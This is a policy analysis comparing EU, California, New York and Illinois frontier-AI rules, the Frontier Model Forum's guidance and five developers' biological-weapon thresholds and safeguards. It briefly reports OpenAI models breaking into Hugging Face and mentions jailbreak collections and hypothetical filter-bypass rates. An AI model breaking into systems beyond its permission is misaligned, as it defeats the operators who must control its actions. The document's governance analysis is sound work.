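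Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

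Staffing is a weak point. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter had called for 100 in the Office's AI safety unit. The Office also depends on what companies tell it. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, recounts this and describes a new channel through which companies that build on someone else's model can complain if the developer's documentation falls short of the act.

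### The four regimes side by side

The table shows how the regimes differ on the five conditions for comparison. The EU column describes what signatories of the Code must give the AI Office, most of which the public never sees.

| Condition | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Ten framework topics, eleven report items | Same, with topics described "in detail" | Same as California | Four named risks, others the developer identifies, and a much longer report |
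| Definitions | Shared definition of catastrophic risk; developers set thresholds | Same | Same | Shared descriptions of the four risks; developers set measurable tiers |
| Measurement | No rules | No rules yet; the office may add publication duties | No rules on tests; machine-readable summaries | No fixed tests; standards for test quality and full reporting of methods |
| Timing | In force since January 2026; report due at release | In force from January 2027; report due at release | Reports from January 2027, frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Report due around release, then normally every six months for top models; enforceable since August 2026 |
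| Verification | Ban on false statements | Ban on false statements | Ban on false statements and a yearly audit of compliance | Outside evaluators; the AI Office can test models itself |

### One developer under all four

A hypothetical company has $2 billion in revenue, sells its models in all four places and has signed the Code. In November 2028 it releases a new model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, having already received its first Illinois audit. Each regime entitles readers and officials to different documents.

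| Place | What the company must publish | What only officials receive |
|---|---|---|
| California | Framework and model report, with redactions explained | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports |
| New York | The same two documents | The same kinds of summaries and reports |
| Illinois | The same two documents, with machine-readable risk summaries, and the redacted audit report with its summary | The same kinds of summaries and reports |
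| European Union | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, where necessary | Full framework, full Model Report and incident reports |

Suppose the company tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. With its safeguards off and ten attempts per question, the model scored 62 percent on a set of laboratory problems, compared with 70 percent for human experts. In its public report, the company might say only that the model stayed below the company's threshold for biological weapons. That could well count as a summary of the result in all three states. The AI Office would receive both scores, an account of how the testers prompted the model and a sample of its answers. The Illinois auditor could see the same records, but would use them to check whether the company ran the test it had promised.

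A reader's location makes little difference, because the company publishes on its website, where anyone can read it. A hospital in Brussels can download the audit report that Illinois requires, and a journalist in Sacramento can check New York's list for the company's name. The strictest publication rule therefore benefits readers everywhere, unless the company writes a separate framework for each regime. No law forbids separate frameworks, and Anthropic already keeps its legal framework apart from its voluntary policy.

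If two companies each publish only a short sentence about their own model, the public cannot tell which model came closer to being dangerous. The AI Office could compare the scores if the companies had used similar tests.

### Federal proposals

Congress could replace the differing state rules with a national standard but has not done so. By December 4, 2026, its members had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law, the newsletter Transformer reported that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones, but none would override stronger state laws.

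The three federal proposals differ in how much they would standardize. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If federal evaluators ran the same tests on every developer's models and published the results, they would supply the common measurements that all three state laws lack. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

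In October 2026, Politico published a confidential Anthropic draft that went further on pre-emption and would have let federal law override some state laws. Anthropic then said it would rewrite that wording, according to The Next Web.

New York and Illinois have planned for a federal law. New York's office may let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule, but their other duties would stay in place. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own act if that standard requires independent audits at least as strict as its own. Congress could still pre-empt both laws without requiring such audits, and the public would then lose the audit reports.

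## The Frontier Model Forum and shared industry practices

California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to explain how they build industry best practices into their safety frameworks, but none of the laws lists those practices. The most likely source is the Frontier Model Forum, a trade body of six AI companies. By the end of July 2026, it had issued 18 short briefs and five longer technical reports, according to its list of *Publications*. These documents give developers a common vocabulary but leave most of the difficult choices to each company.

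### Members, money and mandates

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six were still its only members in June 2026, when its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives (*The AI Security Landscape*). The Forum's page *Our mission* describes three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety, and to help companies, governments and researchers share safety information. The Forum concentrates on severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. It says it doesn't lobby, though it does answer government requests for comment.

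Member fees fund this work. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* reports revenue of $2 million in 2024 and $3 million in 2025, and lists a board of six people, one from each company. Four hold posts in policy or public affairs. The companies' founding announcement, reproduced in *Our purpose*, promised an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds, but the annual report lists none.

Six other companies have published safety frameworks but don't belong to the Forum: Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, calls xAI the only major frontier developer outside the Forum. The public can't know for certain how many of the six companies SB 53 covers, but xAI is the most likely to be covered.

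The Forum and the law also define a frontier model differently. SB 53 bases its definition on the number of computing operations used to train the model, while the Forum's membership definition requires a model to outperform every other model that has been widely available for at least 12 months. A company that trains a very large model with mediocre performance could therefore fall under the law but not qualify for the Forum.

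According to the 2024 version of the Forum's *Membership* page, applicants must also have published guidelines on evaluating risks, conduct safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release, and provide at least three years of financial support. These conditions keep out the companies whose practices probably differ most from the members', so agreement among the six is weaker evidence of agreement across the industry than it might seem.

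### From one company's practice to shared guidance

The Forum's four workstreams cover biology, cyber risks, the security of AI systems, and safety frameworks. In the biology workstream, members' specialists met regularly with outside biosafety experts, and the Forum turned their discussions into three briefs. One classified the kinds of biological test. Another sorted test information into three tiers: information that should be public, information that only trusted experts should see, and information that a company should keep to itself. The third, *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), described an emerging consensus on when a model's biological abilities may call for more testing or stronger safeguards, though members' actual thresholds still differ.

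The tiers could help someone comparing two model reports. If both reports leave out the same details of a biological test, the companies may be following a shared view of what is dangerous to publish, and the reader can learn little about either company from the omission. But the Forum presented the tiers as preliminary thinking, so the reader can't assume that any member follows them.

The Forum may later expand a brief on a general subject into a technical report. For example, it published a brief on thresholds in February 2025 and a full report on them four months later. Experts review cyber material for dangerous details before publication, according to the Forum's page on its *AI-Cyber Workstream*.

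The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million program funded by the Forum's four founding companies and several philanthropic donors. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about solving practical problems in virus research. A shared test like this can make developers easier to compare than a shared definition can, if they run it under the same conditions and publish their scores.

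The Forum's aims include creating "standardized evaluation protocols and reporting requirements", according to its page *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream*. Its list of publications up to July 2026 contains no common template for model reports.

### The technical reports

Four of the five technical reports came out between April and August 2025, shortly before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. They cover capability assessments, thresholds, safeguards and outside assessments, all of which the law now requires a framework to address.

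*Frontier Capability Assessments*, from April 2025, describes the procedures developers use to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities. The Frontier Model Forum calls it a "snapshot of current practices" because the science is changing quickly. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* followed in June.

Later that month came *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), "mitigations" being the Forum's word for safeguards. It sorts them into five types.

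| Type | What the developer does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | Keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model | Removing weapons-related text from the training data |
| Behavioral alignment | Trains the model not to use dangerous abilities | Teaching it to refuse harmful requests |
| Detection and intervention | Watches requests and answers, and steps in | Automatic filters |
| Access control | Limits who can use the model and for what | Identity checks, gradual release |
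| Supporting ecosystem | Helps others defend themselves | Early warnings, tools for defenders |

These categories let a reader tell whether two developers that both claim "strong safeguards" protect their models in the same way. The Forum also acknowledges weaknesses in these safeguards. A user can supply filtered information in a request, and a model may work out something dangerous from harmless chemistry facts. A small amount of extra training may reverse techniques that make a model "unlearn" a subject. A reader who learns from a model report that a company relies mainly on data filtering has good reason to ask what other safeguards it uses.

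The report sets no minimum, however. The Forum writes that "other equally valid approaches exist" and that not every safeguard suits every model. A company that uses one type of safeguard and a company that uses all five could both say their practices are consistent with the report.

*Third-Party Assessments* followed in August 2025. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) is the first report in the series on a single risk. The Frontier Model Forum notes in it that every member's framework lists advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but that setting thresholds for them is hard. A model that finds software flaws for attackers also finds them for the defenders who repair them, so companies have to weigh that benefit against the danger.

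### How the thresholds report handles disagreement

*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) shows both how much the members share and where their agreement ends. The Forum begins with four features of a risk that belongs in a safety framework:

- the model makes the harm more likely than existing tools such as search engines do
- the harm would be severe and large in scale
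- there is a credible path to it, even if it is unlikely
- it could happen very fast or be impossible to reverse

It then identifies three areas where consensus is emerging: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and models that act autonomously in dangerous ways, for example by speeding up their own improvement. At the time, each member's framework covered at least two of the three.

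Forum members had no common numerical threshold for "severe". The Forum mentions tens of billions of dollars as a typical scale of economic damage, while the threshold in California's SB 53 is $1 billion. For deaths, the Forum cites a British government register that classes events with more than 1,000 deaths as catastrophic, while SB 53's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A developer that used the larger figures would overlook some events that the law requires its framework to address.

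The main terms the report introduces describe two thresholds. A model crosses an "enabling capability threshold" when it could enable extreme harm if the developer released it without extra safeguards. The developer then adds safeguards and assesses whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue. The Forum calls that level of risk the "acceptable training or deployment threshold". Crossing an enabling threshold therefore doesn't mean a model is too dangerous to release. A reader who confuses the two could mistake a careful company's warning about its model's abilities for an admission that the released product is unsafe.

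A developer needs a baseline to decide what level of risk is acceptable. The Forum describes a static baseline, which is the level of risk at a fixed date, and a marginal baseline, which is the risk that already exists when the developer releases its model, including the risk from competitors' models.

Two developers with equally dangerous models and the same risk threshold can make opposite release decisions if they use different baselines. Suppose that in 2025 beginners could complete 10 percent of a set of dangerous laboratory tasks with the tools then available, and that by 2028 a rival's model has raised their success rate to 28 percent. Developers A and B have each built a new model that would raise it to 30 percent, and both have promised not to release a model that adds more than 5 percentage points. Developer A uses the 2025 baseline, finds an increase of 20 points and holds its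 model back. Developer B compares its model with the rival's, finds an increase of 2 points and releases it.

A static baseline gives a clear and consistent standard, but it may put a careful company at a disadvantage if others use weaker safeguards. A marginal baseline adjusts to current conditions, but it allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". For example, five releases that each add 4 points would raise the success rate by 20 points without any company breaking a 5-point limit.

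The Forum recommends neither option. It describes the problem as an open question that "may benefit from harmonized practices and approaches across industry". The Forum also doesn't say in the report's summary which companies prefer which baseline, so readers have to check each framework.

### How the law could turn guidance into a reference point

The first of SB 53's ten framework topics is how a developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't define that last phrase or specify who decides what the consensus is. The Forum has a mandate to identify best practices, and its members include six of the largest developers, so a company that needs something to cite will probably turn to it. International standards are a possible alternative. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares them with company frameworks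 and credits the frameworks with concrete mechanisms such as capability thresholds and triggers for new evaluations.

If a developer wrote in its framework that it follows the Forum's report on safeguards, it would have to keep to that statement, and California's attorney general, or from 2028 an auditor in Illinois, could check whether it is true. But a violation would be very hard to prove because the report lists options and allows alternatives. A promise to test safeguards both individually and in combination, as the Forum describes, would be much easier to check.

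The law only requires a developer to describe how it incorporates best practices, and doesn't make the Forum's guidance binding. A company outside the Forum must also address best practices, but it could cite other ones.

#### Whether members use the Forum's terms

Readers could compare members' frameworks more easily if they were written in the Forum's terms, but there is little evidence that they are. In *Frontier Mitigations*, the Forum says that members' frameworks typically assess capabilities first and then safeguards. That description is in the Forum's own words, so it doesn't show that the companies adopted its terms. OpenAI and Microsoft, for instance, still define their own risk levels.

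It is hard to know who borrowed from whom, even where the words match. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, before any of the Forum's technical reports, which drew on members' experience. For example, Meta used the phrase "frontier AI framework" as the title of its policy, the Forum used it in its reports from June 2025, and California used it in SB 53 that September. It would be much better evidence of influence if a company revised its thresholds and cited a Forum report as the reason.

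### What members share in private

Some of the Forum's work never reaches the public. In March 2025 all of its members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information, after about a year of work by their experts and lawyers. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what it covers:

- vulnerabilities, such as "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards
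- threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model
- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with biological weapons

Members may use shared information only for safety and security. The Forum lists nine permitted uses in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), including detecting threats, improving evaluations and fixing vulnerabilities.

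In its *Progress Update* of February 2026, the Forum reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" requests, which either a scientist or an attacker might make. It planned to try sharing with other frontier developers, and was still working on this in May.

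There are good reasons for secrecy. Attackers could immediately use a published collection of working jailbreaks. Companies also want to protect trade secrets and avoid breaking competition law. The Forum warns that companies will share less if they fear penalties or lawsuits.

Outsiders cannot use the exchange to compare developers, however, because the Forum publishes no count of what each company contributed and no record of how quickly each one fixed problems that another had found. The claim that the exchange led to "concrete safety and security improvements" comes from the Forum itself. If members run their models on the same private test datasets, they may be able to compare them far better than the public can.

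The Forum also argues that near misses and early warnings usually belong in voluntary channels, because a broad legal duty to report them would overwhelm officials with minor cases and discourage companies from speaking openly. The Forum itself takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. Its argument is reasonable for minor faults, but the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet California's reporting threshold either. If companies handle events like that only through a confidential channel, the public will not hear of them.

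### The debate over industry-written standards

The most common complaint is that the Forum's members write the standard others will judge them by. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares evaluators funded by the companies they evaluate to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the firms whose bonds they rated. The Forum doesn't rate its members, so the comparison fits a future industry regulator better than the Forum today. Still, its funding and its entire board come from the companies it advises.

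Defenders reply that outsiders don't know enough to write good guidance on their own. Thomas points out that much of the relevant knowledge is secret or unwritten, and that government pay and hiring rules make it hard to recruit the company staff who have it. He also argues that technology companies already influence policy through lobbying, and that a formal process with outside participants would at least be visible. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. Most of FINRA's directors must come from outside the industry. The Forum's board has no such members, so this defense supports a reformed Forum more than the present one.

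Critics can also object that a consensus tends to reflect what every member already does. The thresholds report partly supports this objection, because the Forum surveyed current practice and left the question of baselines open. But *Frontier Mitigations* includes experimental methods that go beyond common practice. The guidance is useful for naming and sorting practices but is a poor measure of whether a practice is good enough.

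The guidance is also not binding. xAI is outside the Forum, and members can ignore the Forum's reports without penalty. Thomas thinks competition makes this a serious weakness, since a company that spends more time on safety releases its models later and loses customers. He cites Anthropic's decision to drop a safety guarantee for new models. The company said that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". He proposes that Congress make membership compulsory for companies above certain thresholds and let a government agency approve or change the rules. State disclosure laws partly achieve what he proposes because they apply to members and non-members alike.

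Competition law limits what the members can agree on. If rivals jointly decide to delay products, a court may treat that as collusion. Thomas explains that FINRA avoids this problem because Congress wrote its role into law. The Forum has no such protection, which may be one reason it offers options and not rules. An agreement on how to report would probably carry less legal risk than an agreement on when to release. If six companies all stated how many attempts a model had at each test, none of them would be limiting what it sold. The reporting changes that would help comparison most may therefore be among the easier ones for the Forum to make.

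#### The plan for a standards authority

Three of the Forum's members now want a separate body with a stronger role. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called for an organization modeled on FINRA that would test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI said in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027.

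*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that the three companies first wanted federal supervision, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. The planned authority would reportedly set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and certify outside auditors. The testing standards would address measurement, for which the state laws have no rules. Certification could matter in Illinois, where each developer will choose its own auditor.

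Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, had already accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but disputes who should write them. Thomas considers this danger small for frontier AI, because models already cost billions of dollars to build and following safety rules adds little to that cost. This addresses the expense of the rules but not Gomez's complaint about who takes part. Thomas's plan would partly address that complaint through independent directors, public comment and an agency that could overrule the industry. The three companies' plan has no government overseer, and they have not yet said how the new body would enforce its standards.

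## One risk in five developers' frameworks: help with biological weapons

The Frontier Model Forum left each company to choose its own baseline and acceptable level of risk. Comparing policies on a single danger shows the effect of those choices. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all cover the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. They differ on how much help is too much, who would receive it and what other sources of help to compare it with.

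### Which documents to compare

Anthropic explains its aims more fully in version 3.4 of its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) than in its separate legal framework. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April 17.

OpenAI also has two documents. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company itself wants to manage the most serious risks. OpenAI names its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53 and as its public summary under the EU's Code of Practice. When it published this second document on May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach.

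OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework because it no longer fit the systems OpenAI was building. OpenAI still applied the framework on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for its newer practices.

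The wording below for Meta and xAI comes from METR's December 2025 catalogue. The Future of Life Institute has since found fuller frameworks at both companies, so their thresholds may have changed during 2026.

### A shared structure

METR looked for nine elements in each policy, from capability thresholds to rules for updating the policy itself. It found all nine in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and six in xAI's. xAI's policy lacked conditions for halting development, an intention to draw out a model's full abilities in tests, and a timetable for testing.

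Most of these policies therefore follow the same steps. The company imagines how a model could contribute to a disaster and describes the ability the model would need. It then tests for that ability and adds safeguards if the model has it. A reader who knows one policy can find the matching passage in another fairly quickly.

METR recorded only whether an element was present, which can hide large differences in strength. Its entry for Anthropic is based on version 2.2 of the company's policy. In version 3.4, Anthropic commits to delaying development in only two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research, and says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases. OpenAI promises to halt development of any model that reaches its Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. A yes-or-no catalogue would give both companies the same entry for "conditions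 for halting development".

Google DeepMind and xAI group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the other three developers group them only with chemical weapons. OpenAI uses its biological tests to set the level for both biological and chemical risk, so readers can learn little about a model's chemical risk from a "High" rating.

### The thresholds and who applies them

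The first table lists each company's threshold, the people whose abilities it concerns, and the baseline for "uplift", the extra help a model gives those people beyond what they already had.

| Developer and version | Threshold | Whose abilities | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Known weapons: can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | Novices | None stated |
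| Same | Novel weapons: can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Well-funded teams that lack a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2, April 15, 2025 | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 |
| Same | Critical: can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or can do the whole job without people | Experts, or the model alone | None stated in the threshold |
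| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 17, 2026 (wording from version 3.0, quoted by METR) | Gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift" that adds expected harm on a severe scale | People with few or moderate resources | A world without generative AI |
| Meta, as METR quoted it in December 2025 | Critical: would "uniquely enable" a listed scenario, such as the spread of known weapons | Low- and moderate-skill actors for known, medium-impact weapons; high-skill actors for worse ones | Implied by "uniquely" |
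| xAI, as METR quoted it in December 2025 | "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures that xAI may utilize" | Malicious users | A test score has none built in |

The second table covers what happens when a model approaches the threshold.

| Developer | Evidence | Safeguard | Who decides | Firm or discretionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tests and other evidence, combined in a written argument about risk | Filters, access controls and protection against theft; the same or stronger for more uses at the novel-weapons threshold | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Firm minimum; anything beyond it is an aim |
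| OpenAI | Automated tests with preset scores, deeper studies, overall judgment | High: safeguards before release. Critical: halt development until standards exist | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal group | Firm duty to act; judgment about what is enough |
| Google DeepMind | Early-warning tests, expert analysis | Safeguards and a supporting safety case before outside release; security for the model's weights | An internal governance body | Firm process; discretion over its content |
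| Meta | Assessment against the listed scenarios | Stop development at the critical level if it can't reduce the risk | The company itself | Firm at the critical level |
| xAI | Mainly benchmark scores | Safeguards for released models; conditions for halting release | The company itself | Discretionary ("may utilize") |

OpenAI's threshold for novices measures their success against what was possible with the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Its threshold for experts has no baseline, although its general criteria for choosing which risks to track do mention 2021. Anthropic compares a well-funded team with one that has only the AI models of 2023, but gives no baseline for novices. Readers therefore can't tell from the wording which company expects more uplift at either level.

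All five companies make the final decision about their own models. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, but the company's leaders appoint its members and can decide without it. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed that version's changes overall but called the new governance section "thin" and found that the framework still relied on internal judgment.

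OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is also less firm than its Preparedness Framework. It repeats the biological thresholds almost word for word, under the names "Tier 2" and "Tier 3", but omits the instruction to halt development at the upper level. Instead, OpenAI may continue developing a model if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. If California can enforce only the document that a company names as its legal framework, it can't enforce OpenAI's clearest promise about the most dangerous models.

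### A hypothetical model under the five policies

Suppose a company has built a new model and tested it with its safeguards off. The figures are invented.

- Beginners with basic science training completed 40 percent of a set of harmless laboratory exercises with the model's help. Similar groups managed 15 percent with the tools of 2021, 30 percent with the best AI models of 2023 and 38 percent with a rival's current model.
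- The model scored 62 percent on an automated biology test.
- A panel of specialists concluded that it couldn't replace a world-leading expert in weapons design.

Testers got past the filters in 2 percent of their attempts when the safeguards were on. The rival's model is available to everyone and has much weaker filters.

**OpenAI.** The study's baseline matches the one OpenAI uses for novices, and the model adds 25 percentage points to it. OpenAI doesn't say how many points count as "meaningful", or how success at harmless exercises translates into an ability to create a weapon. It does set scores in advance for its automated tests. If 62 percent is above the relevant score, the Safety Advisory Group would probably either rate the model High or ask for a deeper study.

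OpenAI might not wait for proof that a model has crossed a threshold. Its Frontier Governance Framework says it has treated models as crossing one when it couldn't rule this out. In July 2025, it decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, according to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*. But OpenAI doesn't promise in the framework to be this cautious again.

A High rating would require OpenAI to add safeguards before release. OpenAI chooses a target for each safeguard case by case, so it decides whether filters that fail 2 percent of the time are good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, likewise finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

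The specialists' finding doesn't rule out a Critical rating either. A model that can't replace a leading expert might still enable such an expert to develop something new, and the panel didn't study that question.

**Anthropic.** Based on the panel's finding, the model does not meet Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. The threshold for known weapons is harder to apply because Anthropic doesn't specify which comparison determines whether a model "significantly" helps. The gain for beginners is 25 points over the tools of 2021, 10 over the AI of 2023 and 2 over the rival.

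If Anthropic decided that the model had crossed the line, it would have to keep its "ASL-3" protections, a set of safeguards it already uses. The filters must be at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which automatically screen requests and answers. The 2 percent figure can be compared with that version's robustness, but an outsider would need to run the same attacks on both systems to do so.

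**Google DeepMind.** The threshold concerns people's resources, which the study didn't record. It also refers to expected harm, so Google DeepMind would have to estimate how a higher success rate in exercises changes the chance and scale of an attack. Two competent teams could easily reach different estimates from the same data.

In version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind added "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant risks that appear before the main threshold. The model might reach the tracked level for biological weapons first. If it reached either that level or the main threshold, the company would assess the risk that remained after its safeguards. For this kind of misuse, the company requires that assessment only before releasing the model externally, so its staff could keep using and developing the model in the meantime.

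**Meta.** Beginners did almost as well with the rival's model, so if Meta counts rival models in the comparison, it is hard to argue that the new model would "uniquely" enable anything, and it would fall short of the critical level. Meta's high and moderate levels depend on the amount of uplift, which would also depend on whether Meta counts rival models.

**xAI.** The score of 62 percent probably matters most under xAI's framework, because METR found that xAI relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks. The result depends on whether xAI uses this test and where it has set the limit. Outsiders can check a numerical limit more easily than a phrase such as "significantly help". But a model can score well on a test of knowledge and give a beginner little practical help, or score poorly and help a lot.

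### Differences of label and differences of substance

Some parts of the policies have different names but similar content. OpenAI uses "High" in one document and "Tier 2" in the other for the same ability, described in the same words. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, OpenAI's High level and Meta's first scenario also share a basic concern that people without much expertise could make weapons that already exist.

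Three of the developers use the word "critical" differently, so a "critical" model would be a different finding at each company. At OpenAI, the word marks the upper of two levels, where a model could help an expert create something new or do the work by itself. Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Level" for its main threshold, which a model can reach by helping people with modest resources. At Meta, the term depends on whether the model alone makes the harm possible.

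Similarly worded thresholds can set different tests. Anthropic's covers help to "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon that could do catastrophic damage, while OpenAI's High level covers help to create a known threat. A model that helped people make a weapon but not deploy it could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. Differences in testing could widen the gap. One company might recruit biology students as its "novices" and another might recruit engineers, who would probably need more help.

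Definitions elsewhere in a document can also change what a threshold covers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Its Frontier Governance Framework includes harms down to SB 53's cutoff of more than 50 deaths. If a model could help a novice make a known weapon that might kill 200 people, that would plainly be a severe harm under the second document but arguably not under the first, although the two thresholds are worded alike.

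The clearest substantive difference is in how the companies handle models that could help create new weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a halt until the company has worked out adequate safeguards. Anthropic would continue, with protections at least as strong as its current ones covering a wider range of uses, and would advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to the most worrying threats. It recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, including much better security against theft of model weights, but says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own.

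This doesn't prove that OpenAI is the more cautious of the two, because the published wording doesn't settle whether its upper level is harder or easier to reach than Anthropic's. Anthropic's level requires that a model could take a team from design to use, which suggests a later trigger. OpenAI's requires that a model enable an expert to develop a threat comparable to the most dangerous known agents, but OpenAI doesn't say how much of the work the model must contribute.

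### Why different thresholds can both be reasonable

A threshold can be judged only together with the safeguard it triggers. One developer might set a low threshold and respond with filters and monitoring. Another might wait for stronger evidence and then restrict the model to customers whose identity it has checked. Either policy could keep the risk low, but comparing only the thresholds would make the second developer look careless.

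Companies have a reason to wait before applying filters, because filters that block dangerous biology also block some legitimate questions from doctors, students and vaccine researchers. Acting early is more attractive to a company that already has good filters and can apply them to every new model at little expense. Google DeepMind's two levels are one way to combine waiting with acting early, since the company applies its safeguards "proportionately" at the lower level.

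The risk also depends on how a company releases its models. Someone who downloads a model's weights can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back, whereas a developer that runs the model on its own computers can change the filters or withdraw it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* uses this difference to argue that biological misuse is a relatively low-stakes problem for models that developers run themselves, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse before anything worse happened. That assumption is risky for biological weapons, since the first serious misuse could itself be a catastrophe. Still, the difference is a good reason for a company that releases weights to act at a lower level of model ability. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, its testing rules call for testers to retrain the model as an attacker might.

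Developers can also combine the static and marginal baselines that the Frontier Model Forum describes. A company can reasonably use a baseline from a fixed date to decide whether a model is dangerous, then consider current conditions when deciding how to respond. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both do roughly this, and they take competitors into account in the second step.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

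Three of the companies have written explicit rules about how a rival's conduct may affect their own safeguards.

The Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The Frontier Governance Framework has no equivalent clause.

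Google DeepMind considers other developers' models as part of its ordinary decision about whether a risk is acceptable. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if similar models are already public and have few safeguards. It may also judge its security for a model's weights adequate if that security matches what others apply to similar models. Unlike OpenAI's clause, the rule for accepting risk doesn't require the company to announce that it has relied on a rival's weak safeguards or to keep its own safeguards stronger.

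Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For biological weapons, the first part sets the ASL-3 protections as a fixed minimum. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which analyzes a version from earlier this year, lists these protections among the commitments that hold whatever rivals do, and version 3.4 keeps them. Anthropic also promises a "significant effort" to match a rival's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost, though this effort need not include a delay.

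Anthropic can still argue that a release is acceptable because rivals' models already pose similar risks. If that argument plays a major role in its decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. The company must also explain how its abilities and safeguards compare with those of its competitors, and acknowledge any risk that is significant in absolute terms.

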